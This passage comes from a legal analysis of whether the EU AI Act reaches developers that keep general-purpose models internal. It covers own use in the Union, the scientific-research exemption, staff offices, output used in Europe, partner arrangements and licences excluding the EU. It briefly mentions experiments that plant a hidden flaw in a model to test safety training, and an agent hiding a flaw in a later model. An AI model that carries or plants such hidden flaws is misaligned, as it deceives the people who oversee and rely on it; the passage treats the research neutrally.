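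But Article 3(11) expressly mentions own use and Article 3(10) does not, which suggests that the drafters meant to include it in only one of the two definitions. The recital's statement that the model "should be considered" to be placed on the market is also awkward for Pistillo, because people usually write that about something that would not otherwise qualify. If the statement creates a legal fiction, it needs support in an article.

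A court that gave most weight to the Act's purpose could still accept the argument, because a specific recital and a plausible safety reason support it, and the definition does not plainly exclude internal supply. The literal reading is somewhat stronger because it explains why Article 2(1)(a) treats systems and models differently. It also gives companies a clearer answer, which matters when they can be fined 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a mistake.

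### Own use has to take place in the Union

The geographical limit is a bigger obstacle in the Californian company's case. Recital 97 refers to a system that a company has "put into service", and a company's own use counts as putting a system into service only if it is "in the Union". The Californian company uses its agent only in California, so the model does not count as placed on the market under the recital.

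Pistillo accepts this limit. He says the argument covers European and foreign developers that make an internal system available for their own use in the Union, such as one that gives access to staff in its European offices. He also notes that nobody knows exactly how courts will interpret "in the Union". The next case, a laboratory with people in Europe, depends largely on that interpretation.

At most, the sentence about systemic-risk models withdraws the exemption for internal processes from a company that the Act otherwise covers. To use it against the Californian company, the AI Office would have to argue that a recital can extend the Act to conduct entirely outside the Union, even though Article 2 requires a connection with the Union. A court is very unlikely to accept that argument.

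### A broader meaning for "placing on the market"

Pistillo's second argument, which he considers less persuasive, does not require the company to put a system into service. He starts with the requirement in Article 3(10) that the supply take place "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act does not define commercial activity, so he looks for its meaning in other EU texts.

The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its manual on product law, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a "business related context". The Union's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation goes further and includes use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". Pistillo combines the two to suggest that a company could place a model on the market by making it available for use on the Union market in its own business. The Guidelines' example about internal processes supports this reading.

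The deforestation regulation is a poor guide here because its drafters included use in a company's own business in their definition. The AI Act's drafters could have done the same but did not. The *Blue Guide* also explains that placing a product on the market requires an offer or agreement between two or more persons. A company that gives its own researchers access to its model has made no such offer.

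Pistillo acknowledges that his interpretation strains the ordinary meaning of the words. The interpretation would also leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, since the second term would add only use outside business. The company's use would still have to take place "on the Union market", which is, if anything, harder to show than use "in the Union". The argument might help the AI Office against a developer that already does business in Europe, but not against one that works only in California.

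### The exemption for scientific research

If, however, a court held that internal use can bring a model within the Act, a laboratory with the necessary connection to the Union would turn to Article 2(6). This provision excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they were developed and put into service specifically for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

The exemption covers only models that a laboratory both developed and put to use solely for scientific research. Under Recital 25, any other AI system remains subject to the Act even if someone uses it for research. For example, the Act still covers a commercial chatbot when a chemist uses it to plan experiments.

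Recital 109 is more generous than Article 2(6) because it says that people who "develop or use" models for scientific research should not have to comply with the duties for models. A laboratory might therefore try to exempt a general-purpose model just by using it for science. Pistillo rejects this because Article 2(6) requires both development and use for scientific research. The judgments listed above support him, since a recital cannot remove a condition in an article.

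The exemption is harder to apply when a laboratory puts a general-purpose model into a system it built specially for science. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks this wording might exempt the specialised system without exempting the model inside it. He notes that the Cambridge Commentary's chapter on Article 2 takes a different view. The Institute for Law & AI launched the Commentary in April 2026 with the chapter on general-purpose models and said it would add other parts gradually, so lawyers have only started to work through the problem.

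Because the exemption refers to output, a laboratory whose exempt research agent designs a new model might argue that the new model is the agent's output and therefore also exempt. Accepting this argument would let a company avoid the Act by having one model build the next. The argument should fail if the company sells the new model or uses it for other work, because the model would then have a purpose besides science.

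### Borrowing a definition from chemicals law

The Act does not define scientific research and development. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which the Act excludes only until someone places the resulting system or model on the market or puts it into service. Whether a research agent is covered could depend on this distinction, so Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which makes a similar one.

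REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. In its guidance, the European Chemicals Agency gives laboratory experiments as an example and explains that controlled conditions limit the exposure of people and the environment. A laboratory might collect the waste and allow only qualified staff to handle the substance.

The other test is the purpose of the work. REACH treats work as product-oriented if it relates to developing a product or to the "further development of a substance". The agency's examples include improving a production process in a pilot plant and investigating new uses for a substance. For AI, Pistillo would treat work as product-oriented if it improves a model's capabilities, a product or the training process.

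The scale test does not transfer well to AI, because software has no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Regulators could use training compute, but serious science is sometimes done on a very large scale. Pistillo gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where one of the papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. Apollo Research accepts that the Commission might treat AI research on a similar scale as scientific. Quantity is also a worse guide to danger in AI, because someone who steals one copy of a model can make as many more as they like.

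The requirement of controlled conditions is more useful. A laboratory can keep an experimental model on isolated computers, limit who has access to it and delete it afterwards. An agent with access to the internet and the company's main code is far less contained. But Article 2(6) does not mention containment, and a court might hesitate to borrow a condition from a law about chemicals.

The purpose test fits the AI Act's wording better, but it becomes unreliable once research succeeds. An AI system might propose a new way for models to learn, which its developer could publish as science and then use in every later model. Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, two lawyers whom Pistillo quotes, point out that a single project can have both scientific and practical applications. Very little AI research would qualify for the exemption if any possible commercial use made it product-oriented,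 but if only immediate use counted, a laboratory could obtain the exemption by waiting to use its results commercially.

According to Pistillo, Michèle Finck's *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) makes a comparison with the GDPR, the Union's data-protection law. A laboratory would prefer this comparison because the GDPR's recitals define scientific research broadly, including applied research, privately funded research and technological development. But if "scientific" included all technological development, there would be little reason for the AI Act's Recital 25 to treat product-oriented research separately. The Cambridge Commentary's chapter on Article 2 is also more critical of the comparison.

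### From a single experiment to a whole laboratory

Interpretability experiments, which try to work out how a model arrives at its answers, are the easiest case. In one example from Pistillo, OpenAI trained models similar to GPT-2, an old language model, and forced most of their weights to zero so that their computations would be easier to follow. The models were small and the researchers wanted an explanation rather than a better product, so both tests point towards the exemption. The same is true when researchers give a model a hidden flaw to see whether safety training removes it.

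The answer changes if the Californian company uses its research agent to run such an experiment. The small model under study may be exempt, but the company trained the agent's model for general use and has already used it on other projects. Under Recital 25, a system is not exempt merely because one of its tasks is scientific. The company would need to assess the two models separately.

A training pipeline that improves capabilities is very likely product-oriented. For example, the agent might write training exercises for the next model or find ways to use the company's chips more efficiently. Pistillo places work on chip efficiency in this category. The company could object that it has no product, but under REACH, developing a substance further is enough to count as product-oriented, and by analogy so is developing a model further. The scale test leads to the same result because the work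 takes place in the company's full training process.

A laboratory that calls all its work science is the hardest case, although calling it science should not matter much. The laboratory would have to show that it trained the model specifically for scientific research and used it for nothing else. Safe Superintelligence would struggle to show this, because it describes itself as having one product, which suggests that its research leads to that product.

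A university or research charity would have a better claim to the research exemption than a private company. The European Commission moved away from an earlier proposal before settling on 10^23 FLOP as its guide to which models are general-purpose, partly because some of the smaller models it had considered came from non-commercial groups that trained them only for research. It said these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This suggests that the Commission will look at who is doing the research and why, though it does not mean that every non-commercial laboratory is exempt or that a private company's work can never count as scientific research.

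A private laboratory that wants to rely on Article 2(6) would therefore need to use its agent only for scientific research. If its staff also used the agent to review contracts or draft letters to investors, research would no longer be the agent's sole purpose.

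## A laboratory with staff or headquarters in the Union

A company that trains a general-purpose model in Paris and keeps it to itself has no more duties under Articles 53 and 55 than a company that does the same in California. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that place models on the Union market, "irrespective of" where they are established. Lawyers usually cite these words to show that American companies can't escape the Act by staying in America, but the words also mean that being based in France does not count as placing a model on the market.

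Staff in the Union can still affect whether the Act applies, because they may use the company's internal tools there, and several of the Act's rules for AI systems depend on where people use a system or its output.

### AMI Labs in Paris

The best-known European laboratory without a product is AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after he left Meta in November 2025. It has its headquarters in Paris and offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, the company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, before it had a product or a research result. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it would start with fundamental research and was not a start-up that "can release a product in three months", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September 2026, Begeek's *World models* still listed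 AMI Labs among the companies that attract money and attention but disclose little about their products.

It is doubtful whether the models AMI Labs wants to build would count as general-purpose. They are "world models", which learn from video and sensor data how physical situations develop. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs to predict the path of a bouncing ball but not its exact texture. LeCun's JEPA design therefore predicts a simplified representation of what will happen next. In InformatiqueNews' *AMI Labs mise sur les World Models et récolte 1 milliard*, he contrasts it with generative models that try to predict every detail. A model that produces only such representations would not meet the Commission's guide for general-purpose models, because it generates no language, images or video.

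However, that guide is not the legal definition. AMI Labs hopes to serve factories, robots, wearable devices and hospitals, and a regulator could reasonably call that a wide range of distinct tasks. The company could reply that its model performs the same task in all of them, predicting physical events.

The reply would be weaker for a world model that can also produce text. In December 2025, LeCun and several engineers who joined AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that handles images and language. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of training data). By that estimate, a language model of this size would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 10 trillion tokens, a large but feasible amount. It would need about 1,000 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so releasing a model this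 small in Europe would almost certainly bring only the basic duties.

AMI Labs also plans to publish open-source code. Publishing only code would probably not place a model on the market, because users would still have to train the model, but publishing the trained parameters could.

### Ten researchers log in from Paris

Suppose the Californian company opens an office in Paris, where ten researchers use its internal coding agent every day. The agent still runs on servers in California.

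The AI Office could first argue that the company has put the agent into service. Under Article 3(11), a company does this when it supplies a system for its "own use in the Union" and for the system's intended purpose. Officials would have to show that the company developed the agent and gave people in Paris access to it for the work it was built to do, which should not be hard. Years of earlier use by Californian staff would not help the company, because the Commission's *Blue Guide*, which Pistillo cites, dates putting into service from the first use within the Union. The company would be the agent's provider, wherever it had its headquarters.

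The company's best objection is that the use takes place in California. The agent changes code and starts training runs on computers there, while the researchers in Paris only send it instructions. The Act does not define "in the Union", so a court could accept this objection, but people normally think of an online service as being used where the user is.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes an American case in which Google made a similar argument. Google was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law and argued that its conduct had occurred on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, emphasising that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. The decision has no authority in Europe, but a European judge could easily reason in the same way.

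The company might also try to rely on the agent's intended purpose, which depends partly on the conditions of use in the company's own instructions. It could write that the agent is for use only in California, but a court would probably ignore that instruction if the company had also given accounts to ten people in Paris.

The legal form of the Paris office matters too. If the office is a separate French company, the Californian parent is supplying the agent to another legal person. That fits the other half of Article 3(11), which covers supply directly to a deployer for first use. Having a separate company also weakens one of the parent's defences. The *Blue Guide* requires an agreement between two persons for placing on the market, and a parent and its subsidiary can make one. If they signed an agreement on access to the model, the AI Office could argue that the parent had placed the model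 itself on the Union market. The parent would answer that an arrangement within a corporate group is not supply on a market, which seems the more natural reading.

### A deployer in Paris

Article 2(1)(b) applies the Act to deployers that have their place of establishment in the Union or are located there. Officials would have to show only that somebody in the Union uses the agent under their own authority. It makes no difference where the company developed the agent or where it keeps the servers. Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers may move their servers out of the Union to avoid the Act, but Article 2(1)(b) would still cover a deployer that moved its servers and stayed in the Union itself.

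It is less clear who the deployer is. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's technical staff could themselves qualify as deployers if they use an internal coding agent in the Union. The objection is that employees use such a tool under their employer's authority, not their own. If a French subsidiary employs the ten researchers, the subsidiary is the obvious deployer.

If the office is only a branch, the deployer is the Californian company, which would argue that it is established in the United States. But Article 2(1)(b) also covers deployers "located" in the Union, and that word would add little if it excluded a company with a permanent office there.

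### Output that reaches Paris

The company could cancel the ten accounts and still fall within Article 2(1)(c) if people in the Union used the agent's output. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company runs its research agent only abroad and shares the results with staff in the Union, who use them. The agent might repair training code in California, and a researcher in Paris might then run it. Recital 12 lists "content" among the outputs of an AI system, so code very likely counts as output.

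Here the Californian company would fall under the Act more clearly as a deployer than as a provider, because it has neither placed the agent on the Union market nor put it into service there. The definition of a deployer has no such geographical limit.

The main objection is that the provision would reach too far. If one line of code on a laptop in Paris were enough, an American firm that wrote a weather app with an AI coding tool would bring that tool within the Act as soon as someone in Spain opened the app. A court could use Recital 22, which refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", to narrow the provision, although the article itself does not mention intention. This would not help a company that gives its Paris office access to the same code as everyone else, since it plainly intends the office to use that code.

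Yew and colleagues (2025) describe a way around the provision. The company could have an engineer in California read the agent's output, make a decision and send only the decision to Europe. It could then claim that people in the Union had used a human's decision rather than an AI system's output. This argument might work for advice about which experiment to run next. It is much less convincing for code that the engineer passes on unchanged, and Recital 22 is expressly intended to prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues found little evidence that companies were already avoiding the Act, so their paper mostly describes what companies might do.

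### What the rules for systems would require

If any of these arguments succeeded, the company would have to follow the rules for AI systems, which require very little for a research agent.

| Rule | What it would mean for the agent | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Support the staff's understanding of AI, with no guaranteed level for any individual | February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
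| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Do not use the agent for social scoring, harmful manipulation or inferring workers' emotions, among other things | February 2025, with two further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Article 6 and Annex III) | Nothing for writing code; risk management, documentation and other duties if the agent evaluates staff | 2 December 2027 |

Article 4 used to require companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the amendments of July 2026, companies only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. The researchers in Paris probably understand the agent better than almost anyone, so a short course and some written guidance should be enough.

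Yew and colleagues give the maximum fine for breaching the prohibitions as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, more than twice the maximum for breaching the model rules. A coding agent's work is unlikely to involve any of the prohibited practices. However, a company that used the agent to infer from webcam footage whether its researchers were bored could breach the ban on inferring emotions at work, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

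The two bans that start in December 2026 could affect some laboratories. They concern AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system into service if producing this material is its purpose, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. Laboratories sometimes keep versions of a model without safety training to study. A laboratory that gave its Paris staff an image generator without safety training would have to argue that limiting access to a few trusted people was a sufficient safeguard.

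Managers would trigger high-risk duties if they used the agent to rank the ten researchers and decide whom to promote, because Annex III lists employers' use of AI to evaluate workers. Article 6(3) exempts some minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amendments postponed them by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. Tech Jack Solutions lists employment among the affected areas.

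Even the high-risk rules would do little about catastrophic risk. Article 9 requires the provider to manage only those risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from the system's intended purpose or foreseeable misuse. For a tool that ranks staff, these are mainly unfair or discriminatory ratings. The company would not have to examine whether the same agent could help someone make a biological weapon or hide a flaw in the next model. If the agent only writes code and runs experiments, Article 9 does not apply at all, so the Act may require less of a company whose software helps train the world's most capable model than of one whose software ranks ten employees.

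Article 2(11) allows France to give workers more protection when their employers use AI. Such a law could help the ten researchers, but it would not require the company to test the agent for dangers to anyone else.

### Only own use in the Union leads to the model duties

The duties that address catastrophic risk fall on the provider of a systemic-risk model. The AI Office could try to impose them through Pistillo's argument from Recital 97, under which putting a system into service can bring the model inside it under the Act. The ten accounts in Paris provide the "own use" in the Union that was missing when everyone worked in California.

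Articles 2(1)(b) and 2(1)(c) do not help the AI Office with this step. Both cover only systems, and a deployer can use a system without placing anything on the market, as can a researcher who runs code that the agent wrote elsewhere.

The company could still argue that Article 2(1)(a) does not cover models put into service, or rely on the exemptions for internal processes and scientific research, but it would have lost its easiest defence. AMI Labs would never have had that defence if it built a general-purpose model into a research tool for its Paris headquarters. The location of a headquarters can therefore matter, but only because people work there.

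If the argument succeeded, ten people logging in from France would oblige the company to evaluate the whole model and secure the infrastructure in California that holds it. A court might hesitate to impose such large obligations because of so few accounts.

### Closing the Paris accounts

The company could quickly avoid much of this by blocking access to the agent from the Union and forbidding Californian staff to log in while travelling there. This would end the company's own use of the agent in the Union and remove the AI Office's best argument for applying the model duties.

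The Paris researchers would then have to work without the company's best model. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. A company that sells its models could let the Paris office use the latest public version, but a laboratory that releases nothing would have to buy a competitor's model for its researchers. They could no longer work directly on the system they were hired to improve.

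Blocking the Paris office's access to the agent would not stop the agent's output from reaching Paris. To avoid Article 2(1)(c) as well, the company would have to keep code written by the agent out of the office, which becomes harder as the agent writes more of it. Engineers in California could review and rewrite all of that code first, but this would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

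Moving the researchers out of the Union would avoid all of these provisions. AMI Labs had only about a dozen researchers in March 2026, when it planned to grow to 50 within six months, and it already has three offices outside the Union. But some researchers would refuse to move, and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank and one of its investors, would presumably object.

Complying with the rules for systems would usually be cheaper than any of this. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some AI systems and models into compliance, which is not much for a company that has raised a billion dollars. A company might well close its Paris accounts to keep the AI Office from examining its most advanced model, but no sensible company would do so to avoid AI literacy training.

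## A laboratory with European partners

A company that closes its Paris accounts may still rent a data centre in Finland, ask a European institute to test its model, or sell the model's discoveries to a Danish drug maker. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available when it supplies the model "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, which could include arrangements that few people would call a release. The first time it does so, it places the model on the market and takes on a provider's duties.

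### Supply, the Union market and commercial activity

The Act does not define "supply", so the European Commission's Guidelines refer to the *Blue Guide*, which requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or another right over a product. A loan or a gift qualifies as well as a sale. No physical transfer is needed, so a login to a model on Californian servers can be enough. The *Blue Guide* excludes intellectual property rights, so a laboratory can sell a European firm a patent on its training method without supplying the model.

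An offer can place a product on the market before anyone accepts it, but only if the product already exists. A contract signed halfway through training, for later delivery, therefore does not yet place the model on the market. This rule suits toys better than language models, because developers keep changing the models after launch. A court would probably ask whether the model was ready for the customer to use.

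Supplying a model to one European partner is enough to place it on the EU market. Product law normally looks at each item separately, as the European Commission's *What does it mean 'making available a product on the Union market'?* explains to makers of energy-efficient goods, so a manufacturer places each fridge on the market individually. For AI models, the Commission asks instead when the developer made the model available "for the first time", and it describes supply to "a downstream actor", in the singular. Article 3(10) sets no minimum number of customers, and a firm that builds one lift for one hotel has still sold a lift. Both points count against any objection from a laboratory that a private deal with one partner is not a market.

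The supply must also be for the Union market, which under the *Blue Guide* means that the supplier intends the product for end use in the Union. A contract with a Munich company that will use the model only at its plant in Texas would probably not qualify. Offering the model on a website that Europeans can open would probably not qualify either if the supplier makes no effort to sell to them.

"Commercial activity" means supply in a business-related context. Officials look at how regularly the supplier provides such products, what the product is and what the supplier intends. The definition normally excludes a charity that occasionally gives something away, but it covers a non-profit organisation that operates like a business. Supply can be commercial even when it is free, because Article 3(10) expressly covers free supply. A laboratory that has no revenue but has several billion dollars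 from investors would find it hard to argue that its supply is non-commercial.

### Renting a data centre for training

In a hypothetical case, the Californian company rents chips in Finland for a five-month training run. The data centre's owner stores the model's parameters on its disks but has no right to use them, so the company has not supplied the model to anyone. The *Blue Guide* also says that making a product in the Union for export does not place it on the Union market, and Article 2(8) excludes development work wherever it happens. Union rules on data centres may apply to the building, but they do not make training count as releasing the model.

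Using the finished model on Finnish servers is a little riskier. A company whose Paris researchers log in to Californian servers would want to argue that use takes place where the servers are. If a court agreed, staff in California who used a research agent on Finnish servers would be using it in the Union, and the company might have put that system into service there. The more natural view is that people use an online tool where they are sitting. On that view, the California staff would be using the agent outside the Union, but the Paris researchers would be using the Californian system inside it.

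### Access for safety testing

One real case of safety testing involves Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic first gave a preview version to selected partners in April 2026 under a security programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the partners were 12 American technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained the later Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the agency was testing the model in September.

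Anthropic gave ENISA a right to use the model, so there was probably a supply in the *Blue Guide*'s sense. It is much harder to call this supply commercial. A public agency that examines a model for dangers is not a customer, and developers would have a strong reason to refuse access if showing a model to European officials brought it within the Act. Testing by an independent institute is therefore unlikely to count as placing the model on the market if the laboratory has released nothing.

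The *Blue Guide* exempts units that a manufacturer hands over for testing, but only while they are still at the production stage. The exemption suits an unfinished model better than one like Mythos 5, which other organisations were already using. How the institute uses the model also matters. If its staff stopped testing the model and began using it to find security holes in hospital software, they would be using a finished tool for its intended job. A developer that hoped to sell the tool to hospitals later would then find it hard to deny a commercial purpose.

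In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS called it unclear whether the EU had any authority over Mythos during the restricted launch, and thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for testing before release. That seems generous, since partners in a security programme presumably want to protect their software more than to evaluate Anthropic's model. Anthropic can argue more simply that it supplied its American partners outside the EU.

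### A university and a free trial

Computer scientists at a hypothetical university in Leuven might study the laboratory's model itself, for example to learn how it stores facts about chemistry. Article 2(8) excludes research "regarding" an AI model before its release, so lending the university a copy for this purpose should not bring the laboratory under the Act.

If its chemists instead use the model to plan experiments, they are doing research with the model rather than on it, and the exclusion fits poorly. Whether the Act applies would then depend on whether the laboratory was acting commercially. If the partners all publish the results and the laboratory gets nothing else, it can argue that it made an occasional contribution to science. If it receives a share of any patents, or wants the chemists to become paying users, the arrangement looks commercial. The exemption for models built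 solely for scientific research would not cover a general-purpose model that the laboratory also uses for other work.

A free trial with a company is a much clearer case. Suppose a Dutch insurer uses the model for three months to read its customers' claims and pays nothing. This meets every part of the definition, because the insurer has a right to use the model in the Netherlands and the laboratory hopes to win a customer.

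Calling the trial a test before release would not exempt it, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions and the trial uses real insurance claims. For a systemic-risk model, a trial with even one insurer would bring the full duties on evaluation, security and incident reporting, and the laboratory would have to appoint its representative in the Union before the trial began. A laboratory that wanted to avoid these duties could run the trial with a company outside the Union.

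### A copy for a subsidiary or an investor

A hypothetical Irish subsidiary that only keeps a backup of the model's parameters has not received the model "for distribution or use", although sending the parameters to Europe sounds more like supply than any of the earlier examples. Under the *Blue Guide*, goods in a manufacturer's stock are likewise not on the market until the manufacturer supplies them. If the subsidiary's staff start to use the backup, the company faces the same arguments as it did over its Paris office. If the subsidiary sells access to outsiders in the Union, the model is on the market.

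An outside investor, such as a French fund, might lend the laboratory money and take a copy of the model as security, with no right to run it unless the laboratory fails to repay. This is probably not placing the model on the market, because the laboratory has not supplied it for use. It probably is if the fund's analysts may run the model to choose investments. The European Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market, and an investor that receives a working copy along with its shares is very similar to a customer.

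The laboratory can demonstrate the model to investors without taking this risk. The *Blue Guide* does not treat a demonstration under controlled conditions as placing a product on the market, provided a visible sign states that the product is not yet for sale. An afternoon demonstration in Paris, with the laboratory's own engineers operating the model, should qualify.

### Selling results while the model stays hidden

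Now the laboratory keeps the model on its servers in California and sells only its outputs. For example, it might sell a promising molecule to a Danish drug company and the design of a braking program to a Czech carmaker, without giving either buyer access to the model.

The nearest real case is Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company related to Google DeepMind. Pistillo cites the two companies' use of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of internal deployment of a model that is not general-purpose. The European Commission would likewise not treat a model that can only simulate physical systems as general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A molecule found by a specialised model therefore raises no problem under the model rules. Problems arise when a general-purpose model reads the scientific literature, proposes the molecule and writes the code to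 check it.

On the wording of Article 3(10), the laboratory has supplied the Danish company with a molecule, not the model, which the company has no right to use. The *Blue Guide* adds that making something for one's own use does not place it on the market unless the relevant law covers own use. The AI Act's articles cover own use only for AI systems.

The European Commission's example of internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties supports the opposite conclusion. Read literally, the example covers the sale, because the laboratory provides a product to a third party, the Danish company, and the model invented that product. The laboratory would again answer that an example in guidance cannot override Article 3.

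#### Was the model essential?

If the laboratory's chemists would never have found the molecule themselves, the model was essential to discovering it. But if "providing" a product means delivering it, the model isn't essential to providing the molecule, because the laboratory could delete the model before the sale and still deliver the molecule. The braking program is similar if the carmaker buys it once. It is different if the laboratory promises ten years of updates that it needs the hidden model to write.

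The Commission's case would be strongest against a continuing service. For example, 200 engineering firms in the Union might send in questions every morning, and an employee in California might paste each one into the model and email back the answer. The firms would get nearly everything that paid access would give them, except a login. If the Act did not cover this arrangement, any developer could avoid the model duties by hiring people to copy and paste. A court might be inclined to find that the firms were using the model and that the employee was only relaying their questions and its answers.

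#### Is a European buyer enough of a link?

The Commission's example is unclear about whether the "third parties" must be in the Union. The phrase "in the Union" comes at the end, after the separate ground about people's rights, and may not apply to them. Without some limit, a laboratory that sold a molecule to a firm in Texas would have placed its model on the Union market, which cannot be right. The obvious limit is that the buyer must be in the Union.

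That connects the molecule to the Union, but Article 3(10) requires the model itself to be connected to the Union market. The model never left California, and nobody in Denmark used it. The Act covers some output used in the Union, but only through a provision about systems. The drafters could have added models to that provision if they had wanted the sale of a model's output to trigger the model duties.

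The AI Office could reply that the buyer's location should matter more than the server's, since otherwise a company could serve the whole of Europe from abroad. This argument is persuasive for the 200 engineering firms, which direct the model's work from inside the Union through their questions. It is much less persuasive for a molecule that the laboratory discovered before it had a buyer. The Office would have an additional argument if the results concerned individuals. For example, if a laboratory sold a Spanish bank a ranking of the bank's borrowers, the ranking could affect the rights of people in the Union, which is the other ground in the Commission's example, though the laboratory would still say that it had supplied only a ranking.

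For a single molecule or design, a court would probably side with the laboratory, because the Commission's example goes further than the definition it is supposed to illustrate. In *EU's new Blue Guide*, the law firm Noerr similarly objected to the Commission widening legal definitions in the *Blue Guide* under the name of guidance. The Commission could still act on its own reading, and the laboratory would then have to go to court. The analysis would also change if the braking program contained a smaller model derived from the hidden one, because the carmaker would then receive a model as well as a design.

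| Arrangement | Supply of the model? | For the Union market? | Commercial activity? | Placed on the market? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a data centre for training | No | No | Yes, but only the rental | No | High |
| Safety testing by an institute | Probably | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not | Moderate |
| University research on the model | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on the terms | Probably not, because Article 2(8) excludes it | Moderate |
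| University research with the model | Yes | Probably | Depends on what the laboratory gains | Unclear | Low |
| Free trial with one company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Backup held by a subsidiary, or sealed copy held by an investor | Possession only | No | Probably | Probably not | Moderate |
| Working copy for an investor's own business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly high |
| One-off sale of a molecule or design | No | The result only | Yes | Probably not, despite the Guidelines | Moderate |
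| Continuing service based on a hidden model | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Unclear | Low |

### Who is the provider of a joint model?

When two organisations develop a model together, the Act's duties may fall on only one of them. If neither places the model on the EU market, the model has no provider on the ordinary reading of the Act, even if much of the money or talent behind it was European.

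When a joint model reaches the market, the European Commission looks first at who put it there. If a Swedish institute pays the Californian laboratory to train a model and then publishes it, the institute is the provider, even though the laboratory did all the technical work. If the laboratory publishes the model through somebody else's online repository, the provider is the laboratory, not the repository. If a consortium has several members build a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case and does not say who the provider is when two equal partners have no coordinator. Such partners would be wise to settle this in their contract, although the contract would not bind the AI Office.

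One partner can also train the model and the other modify it later. A partner that makes a large enough modification can become the provider of the modified model. When deciding who made the modification, the Commission may consider who controls the model's parameters. If the Swedish institute retrains the model remotely on the laboratory's servers, and the laboratory never shares the parameters, the laboratory might count as having modified it.

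A laboratory that releases nothing can become a provider through a partner's decision. Suppose a Californian laboratory gives its model to a company in Japan, which builds the model into an AI system and starts selling the system in Italy. The European Commission would then treat the model as placed on the Union market and the laboratory as its provider. The laboratory can prevent this by excluding distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the Japanese company would become the provider.

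The Commission describes this option only for partners that receive the model outside the Union. If the laboratory supplies the model to an Italian company for use in Italy, a clause saying that the model is not for the Union market would contradict the deal. With a Japanese partner, the clause has no drawback for the laboratory, and the contract should include it even if the partner has no plans to sell in Europe.

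## A developer that releases some models in the Union and withholds others

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the Union, so they have a provider's duties for those models, and the AI Office already knows whom to contact at each company. A laboratory that has released nothing has no such duties and no such established contact. But the Act's duties apply to each model separately, so selling one model in the Union does not by itself make a company answerable for another that it withholds. Some developers release a model only outside the Union, while others keep a model for themselves and perhaps a few partners.

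### Excluding Europeans by licence

In 2024 and 2025, Meta used licence terms to keep some of its Llama models from European developers. Llama models are open-weight, meaning that Meta publishes their parameters for download. The acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, withheld rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The text-only models had no such restriction. Meta repeated the exclusion in April 2025 for Llama 4, whose models were all multimodal. The company blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, although its objections at the time concerned data-protection law and training on Europeans' posts more than the AI Act.

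The exclusion had a large exception for end users of products that contained the models. A firm in Texas could build Llama 4 into a travel app and sell it in Spain without breaching the licence. The model would then have a provider in the Union, probably Meta.

Under the Guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields also explains, the original developer remains the provider when another company brings its model into the Union, unless the developer has clearly excluded the Union market. Meta would struggle to rely on this exception because it excluded only certain licensees and expressly let Europeans use finished products.

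Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator the Chinese company published in December 2024, comes much closer to what the Guidelines require. The licence does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids licensees from using or distributing the model or its output there.

| What the licence excludes | What happens next | Probable provider of the model |
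|---|---|---|
| Developers in the Union, as with Llama 4 | A Texan firm sells an app containing the model in Spain | The original developer |
| All use and distribution in the Union, as with HunyuanVideo | A Texan firm sells an app containing the model in Spain | The Texan firm |
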